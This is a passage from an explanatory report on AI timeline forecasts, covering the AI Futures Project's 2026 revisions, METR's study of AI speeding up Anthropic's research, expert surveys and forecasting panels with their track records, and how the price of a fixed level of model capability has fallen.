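*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his revision.

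The authors described the August forecasts as slightly earlier and otherwise little changed. Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months, a small shift compared with the group's uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

On 10 November the group revised its forecasts much further, and all its members now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029; his August date of November 2027 was for a different milestone, the automated coder. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, as thezvi reports. The group's estimates for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so as a group they did not predict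 human-level AI in software by then.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The largest single reason for the November revision was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published five days earlier. According to thezvi, who quotes the study at length, METR's researchers did about 15 interviews and had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff numbers and internal surveys.

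METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

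Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic models that nobody outside the company could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models.

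METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, but other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, who reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If a researcher spends half the week waiting for experiments to run and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the week's work takes 54% as long, a 1.8-fold speedup.

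Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic made cuts to METR's 100-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much."

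Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because METR relies on the company's cooperation for access. The concern is fair, but there are signs that METR reached its own conclusions. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. The study is probably the best available evidence on AI's effect on AI research, but readers have to trust METR's judgement for its most important claims.

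### From METR's estimates to 2027

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. The measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, and attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI gives a pace of 1.72 from AI alone. If the causes multiply instead of adding, a doubled pace gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. METR's uncertainty affects the result much more than the choice of method does. For a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3, the second method gives an effect of AI between 1.2 and 2.4.

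Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. Suppose half of all progress comes from larger training runs and half from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Researchers' productivity would have to rise by more than 2.4-fold, because better methods also depend on a limited supply of chips for experiments.

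This was unlikely under the group's model. Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect of at least 1.7 by November. The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
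| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

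The last method gives the earliest date and is also the hardest to trust. It keeps only the simulated futures in which AI's effect in November was about 1.7. If the simulations come from the August version, which gave such an effect less than a 4% chance, at most a few in every hundred remain. The world may be following one of these unlikely paths, but the forecast's structure may also be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations would be wrong about what comes next too.

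The forecast date moves later if we also assume that AI's effect was 1.2 in May. The part of the effect above 1 would then have grown from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, doubling about every three months, but most of the simulations that reach 1.7 rise even faster.

The authors published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the model went wrong highly preliminary and could not settle on an explanation. Staff may also exaggerate the speedups they report. The methods mostly agree on 2027, but several of them use Anthropic's data, so a problem with that data could affect them together.

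### Other explanations for the speedup

Imas and Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which Anthropic began scaling up its training runs faster. But a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and the AI agents that its researchers use.

Spending on agents is difficult to classify. If a company pays for ten times as many agents and research speeds up, both AI and money are responsible. The distinction matters mainly for forecasts, because better models could keep speeding up research without a larger budget, while a speedup that depends on spending will weaken when the budget can no longer grow as fast.

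Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. A company that is behind can also advance quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have shown to work. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

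Benjamin Todd raised similar possibilities in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He pointed out that Mythos was a single data point, perhaps the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. He also thought Anthropic's revenue growth might slow once it had caught up with OpenAI. The estimated acceleration rose when METR included the three newer internal models, which weakens the first point, but those models don't show that other companies were speeding up too.

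Two fairly modest corrections would bring the estimate close to what forecasters had expected. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 20% below normal, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times, not 1.9. If AI also caused half of the increase over the normal pace, instead of 80%, its effect would be about 1.26 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Both corrections are guesses, but the redacted report gives outsiders little basis for rejecting them.

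METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. However, research that depends on taste may not have accelerated as much as scores on checkable tasks.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and was not confident. This weakly supports the column of equal steps in the illustration above over the column in which each step is twice as hard.

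### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

The group has compared the 2025 scenario with events several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, the group put the figure at about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. In November it claimed that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

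The grades average many different measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was slightly ahead of the path that the 2025 model should have produced, but it grew at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

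Second Thoughts reports that, by the authors' own estimate, the speedup from AI had reached only 17% of what they had predicted by then, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The 17% figure was low largely because the authors had come to believe that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought when writing the scenario. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original one for the start of that year.

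The 75% grade and the November claim can therefore both be true. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world would have covered about 14 of the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026. That would put it where the scenario was in June 2026, about five months behind. On the single measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, METR's estimate puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario. This measure moved from among the furthest behind to ahead because METR had access to private data and unreleased models, and probably also because AI improved during 2026.

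If both comparisons are right, the scenario overestimated how capable AI had to be before it sped up research this much, and progress should be faster from here than the grades suggest. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high or apply only to Anthropic, in which case the broader grades are a better guide. Naam's comparison of forecasts with the companies' records of real assignments favours this more cautious reading.

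The cautious reading still gives early dates. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 and superintelligence in late 2028, rather than at the end of 2027 as in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation at 65% and allowed for slower growth in computing and staff. They got mid-2028 for full automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence. These calculations assume that events will follow the scenario's order, and some have not. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no sign that it had.

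## Surveys and forecasting panels, and how their answers have scored

The AI Futures Project's dates depend on the judgement of a few people who explain their reasoning at length. Surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom give only numbers. It is too early to score anyone's date for human-level AI, but many forecasters have also made predictions for 2025 and 2026, and the results give some idea of how well they judged the pace of progress.

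### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It contacts people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how the group turns the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate their probability for every year, then averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

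| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the answers in the last row only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). By then they were 21 months old. The researchers had answered before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model with a time horizon of an hour in METR's table, so they may well expect HLMI sooner now.

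Researchers' views on particular abilities don't easily explain the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. In both years, researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. Those dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and seem to have changed researchers' general sense of the pace of progress much more than their views on individual tasks.

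In the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who filled in a forecasting survey at about the same time, most of whom had heard of it through the AI Digest newsletter. The survey used the same definition of HLMI, and half of the respondents expected it by 2030, 12 years before the researchers' date. They were mostly early in their careers and followed AI news closely, so they were no more neutral a sample than the researchers.

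### How wording moves the date by decades

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. Each question went to a different, randomly chosen group of researchers, so the gap probably comes from the questions rather than the people answering them.

The questions differ in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question did not, so some respondents may have allowed for wars or bans. It also came after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who had just answered 2090 for surgeons could hardly answer 2050 for all occupations.

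The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. AI has since made some of its fastest progress there.

Grace and colleagues suggest two other possible causes. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may be forecasting when employers will adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to. Nobody knows how much each contributes.

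Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. Half the respondents name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, and the other half give the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. When researchers named the year by which HLMI was 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years away. When others gave the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. If researchers had settled views, the second answer would also have been about 50%. AI Impacts gives both versions equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate. Used alone, one version puts HLMI 17 years away and the other puts it 34 years away.

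The method of averaging also affects the date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of full automation by 2080 at 2%, 5% and 95%. The mean is 34%, which is not close to any of their answers, while the median is 5%. The real answers for 2080 and 2100 are similar, with one large group near zero and another near certainty. Adamczewski merges the questions about tasks and occupations and uses the median, though he has little confidence that it is better. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

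A headline could therefore cite 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey. Changes between rounds are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions very similar. Both dates moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, so researchers have clearly come to expect human-level machines sooner, though it is unclear when.

### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answers new questions every month. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round held in April and May 2026.

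The panel's definition of AGI sets standards for performance and cost, and also requires the system to be on sale, so a model that a company kept to itself would not count. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

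The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century that AGI exists. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 accounts for this, giving a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. This conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Metaculus forecasters have moved much further. Their median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters on the site can change their forecasts at any time, so the median responds to a new model within days or weeks, whereas the AI Impacts figures took 21 months to appear.

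Betting markets can respond just as fast, but they work poorly for distant dates because a bet ties up money until it pays. At 5% interest, $31 grows to $100 in 24 years. A trader would therefore have no reason to pay more than $31 in 2026 for a contract that paid $100 in 2050, even if the payment were certain.

A small survey from October 2026 gives a much earlier date than LEAP. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. Yet 52% also thought that it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

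| Group | Asked | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's tests | about 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | Matching a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

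The definitions can't explain all of these differences. LEAP's date for AGI is eight years later than the researchers' date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. Part of the gap may come from the high standard LEAP sets in every desk job. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers do.

### How a forecast gets a score

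A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, and it doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

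Suppose four out of five events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 80% is perfectly calibrated and scores (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5, or 0.16. A forecaster who gave 95% to the four that happened and 10% to the one that didn't scores (4 × 0.05² + 0.1²) / 5, or 0.004. A forecaster who gives every event 50% always scores 0.25.

The event also needs a clear test. According to Lee, Nathan Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them come true, so he can't take credit when only the easiest one does.

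Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the claim that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 passes. Forecasts of earlier dates can be scored sooner. Someone who gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 will score 0.16 if it arrives by then and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2060 could be wrong for decades before being scored, unless AGI arrives earlier.

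Even a forecast that comes due soon may do little to show which group forecasts better. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both close to the perfect score of 0. The scores will differ much only if he does, at 0.98 and 0.83.

Forecasters therefore use shorter-term questions as stand-ins, such as scores on AI tests, the revenue of AI companies or the share of work done with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP round of such questions, covering AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres. These questions can be scored within a few years, but each measures only part of what human-level AI would have to do.

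### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which earned them Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Across that question and three AI tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

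The same forecasters overestimated green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes. So a habit of doubting new technology doesn't fully explain their mistake about AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the extended trend. This supports using trends for short-range forecasts, though many questions were about things that change slowly, which favors both rules.

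In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the more recent forecasts with what happened. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel that August. He forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Most of the panel forecast a lower score. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

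The table sets some of the forecasts he discusses beside those of AI Digest's 421 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 41% |
| AI Digest median | SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI Digest median | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest median | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30 billion |
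| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most of LEAP | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| LEAP superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

AI Digest's forecasters predicted AI's test scores well. They overestimated its score on SWE-bench Verified, so their errors were not all on the pessimistic side. The LEAP panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were less accurate, even though it made them later.

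Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year gains two points in the first year and eight in the third.

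Forecasts about the whole economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Most underestimated AI companies' revenue, but Todd may have overestimated it when he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

An earlier analysis on Open Philanthropy's site found a similar mixture of errors in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing, the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, some economic indicators. Forecasters have therefore been underestimating test scores for some time, but those who do so don't necessarily underestimate everything else.

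The LEAP panel's forecasts for time horizons became outdated before the round closed. When the round opened on 20 April, the record at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon it then estimated at 3.1 hours. The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so with a doubling time of four to seven months, AI would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027.

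### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, but her predictions for 2026 looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

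In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She considered the 12-hour figure too uncertain to take literally, but of the collection's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. It seemed implausible to her that after ten more months of progress agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

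Her new forecast requires very fast growth. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 68 hours in ten months if it doubled every four months, and to about 130 hours if it doubled every 89 days, the fastest of METR's estimates. It may never be possible to score either forecast properly, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

The stand-in might also mean little for tasks that long. A manager can divide a year-long project into many smaller jobs, but a one-hour bug is too small to share usefully among colleagues. Cotra suggests that if all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into jobs that workers could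 do without that understanding might take two months.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest apparent miss concerns mathematics. Todd reports that the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. By October the company claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems.

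Mathematicians haven't yet validated the prize solution, and doing so could take several years, so the survey date can't yet be called wrong. If the solution holds up, the date was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted much faster progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%.

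### Company leaders' predictions

Unlike most forecasters, company leaders have tended to expect too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The site collects "the loudest public predictions", so these three don't show how often company leaders are right. Altman's prediction is vague enough that another judge might mark it as partly right.

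Amodei's prediction may have come true slightly late at his own company. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). This is Anthropic's own account, and other companies may be far behind.

At Davos the same month, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months. The 12 months end in January 2027, but this will probably take longer than predicted too, because OpenAI's agents still often needed human help in October and writing code is only part of an engineer's job.

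Todd thinks that leaders were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that someone who heard them say six months and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His rule turns the Davos forecast into a range from July 2026 to January 2029, which is not very helpful. Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, so it may fit the next few years less well. The rule also gives no reason to think that a ten-year forecast would be off by the same factor.

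### Whether near-term misses should change distant dates

Almost all these forecasts underestimated AI progress on tests, but Sarma and colleagues are cautious about inferring that AGI will also come sooner than forecasters think. No forecast of AGI has come due, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

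The 2022 tournament supports them to some extent. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on questions whose answers are now known and their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. AI Digest's survey gives a more direct comparison, because it covers the date of AGI rather than catastrophes. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The latter did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

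One reason is that a distant date depends on separate estimates of how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 thinks that AI must gain 100 points on some index, at four points a year, which gives 2050. If AI then gains eight points a year, the date moves to about 2037. But she may also learn that AI can score very well on the index while most jobs go on as before, and decide that it needs to gain 200 points, which returns her date to 2050.

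Mathematics may be an example of this. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected HLMI 12 years before AI solved a famous open problem. If AI has already solved one, they were wrong about the order as well as the speed. Moving their HLMI date earlier by the same 28 years would put it in 2014, so the error in one forecast can't be applied directly to the other. The error arose partly because AI has advanced quickly and partly because research mathematics was easier for AI than some ordinary work.

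The misses should still be some evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AGI before 2035, and thinks a surprising jump in test scores has a 40% chance if AGI is that close and a 20% chance if it isn't. After seeing the jump, they should raise the 30% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.14), or 46%. If the jump is equally likely in both cases, they should stay at 30%. The near tie between AI Digest's two groups suggests that the 2025 results did little to distinguish the two cases. The 2026 results are probably more informative, because they were much further from what slower forecasters expected.

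LEAP's members changed their views modestly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them both times how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Almost three-quarters of them moved by less than a point. They may have judged correctly that test scores are weak evidence about the economy, or they may have been slow to revise their earlier answers.

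In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of 2029 fits the pattern. If the pattern holds, the usual date reflects the forecasters more than it reflects progress in AI, perhaps because a date 20 years away is close enough to interest people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Sarma and colleagues note that the study had little data.

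The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern only in part. The researchers' HLMI forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024, whereas someone who always says "20 years" would have kept the distance the same. Their last two answers, however, are within the 15-to-25-year range, and so is LEAP's 2050. The AI Futures Project and Metaculus give much nearer dates.

If a forecaster expects next year's news to move her date earlier, she already has a reason to move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction can mean she is revising too slowly. Researchers' forecast dates for HLMI have moved earlier three times in a row. This is weak evidence that they revise too slowly, because the first move was only a year, but it is stronger when combined with the missed forecasts on tests and time horizons.

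How much forecasters should revise a distant date depends on why they chose it. Someone who chose 2050 because they expected AI to need until 2030 to do eight-hour tasks reliably should now choose a much earlier date. There is less reason to revise a 2050 forecast based on models' inability to learn on the job, since neither FrontierMath nor METR's tasks test that ability. LEAP's published medians combine both kinds of forecast, and the results so far are evidence mainly against the first kind.

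## How the abilities of earlier models became cheap and common

Most dates in surveys are for when a machine will first be able to do people's work. How soon ordinary firms could use such a machine is a separate question. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, offer some evidence. Each model's level of ability was once among the best available and later became very cheap.

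### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI measured how quickly an ability gets cheaper by choosing a test score and recording, at each date, the price of the cheapest model that had reached it. The table shows these prices for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

| Date | Model at GPT-3.5's level or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
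| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, updated | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell by a factor of almost 290 in 23 months, and OpenAI itself made the first tenfold cut within four months. The price of GPT-4-level performance on the same exam fell from $37.50 to $0.18 between March 2023 and February 2025, a factor of about 210.

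Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on which of six tests it used. In December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat GPT-4 on hard science questions for $0.12, but fell short of it on MMLU. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue.

More recent estimates are mostly lower, and they disagree.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
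|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing a task | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (about 40%) |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate track the cheapest way to reach a given result. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates the average relation between price and capability, including models that few careful buyers would choose. This explains only part of the difference between the estimates. When Zhu counted only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 37% a year for one level and 57% for a higher one. The period he studied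 leaves out 2023 and 2024, when some of the largest price cuts took place. His main index did not fall between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty over so few months is large.

Human-level AI would become widely available much sooner if its price fell quickly. A program that cost $2,500 an hour when it first appeared would meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25-an-hour test in two years if its price fell tenfold each year, and in nine years if it fell at Zhu's rate.

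Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in cost. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4, which is consistent with the doubling of GPU performance per dollar every two years that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports. Better algorithms contributed about 3.2. The remaining factor of about 1.15 is the gap between the fall for all models and the fall for open-weight ones, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition reducing profit margins. By the same method, competition contributed a factor of 2.5 on a mathematics test. That part of the fall can't continue indefinitely, because margins can shrink only so far.

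Prices fell fastest for the abilities that had appeared most recently. The price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. Human-level AI might therefore get cheaper very quickly just after it arrives, when its developers have few competitors and have had little time to make it efficient.

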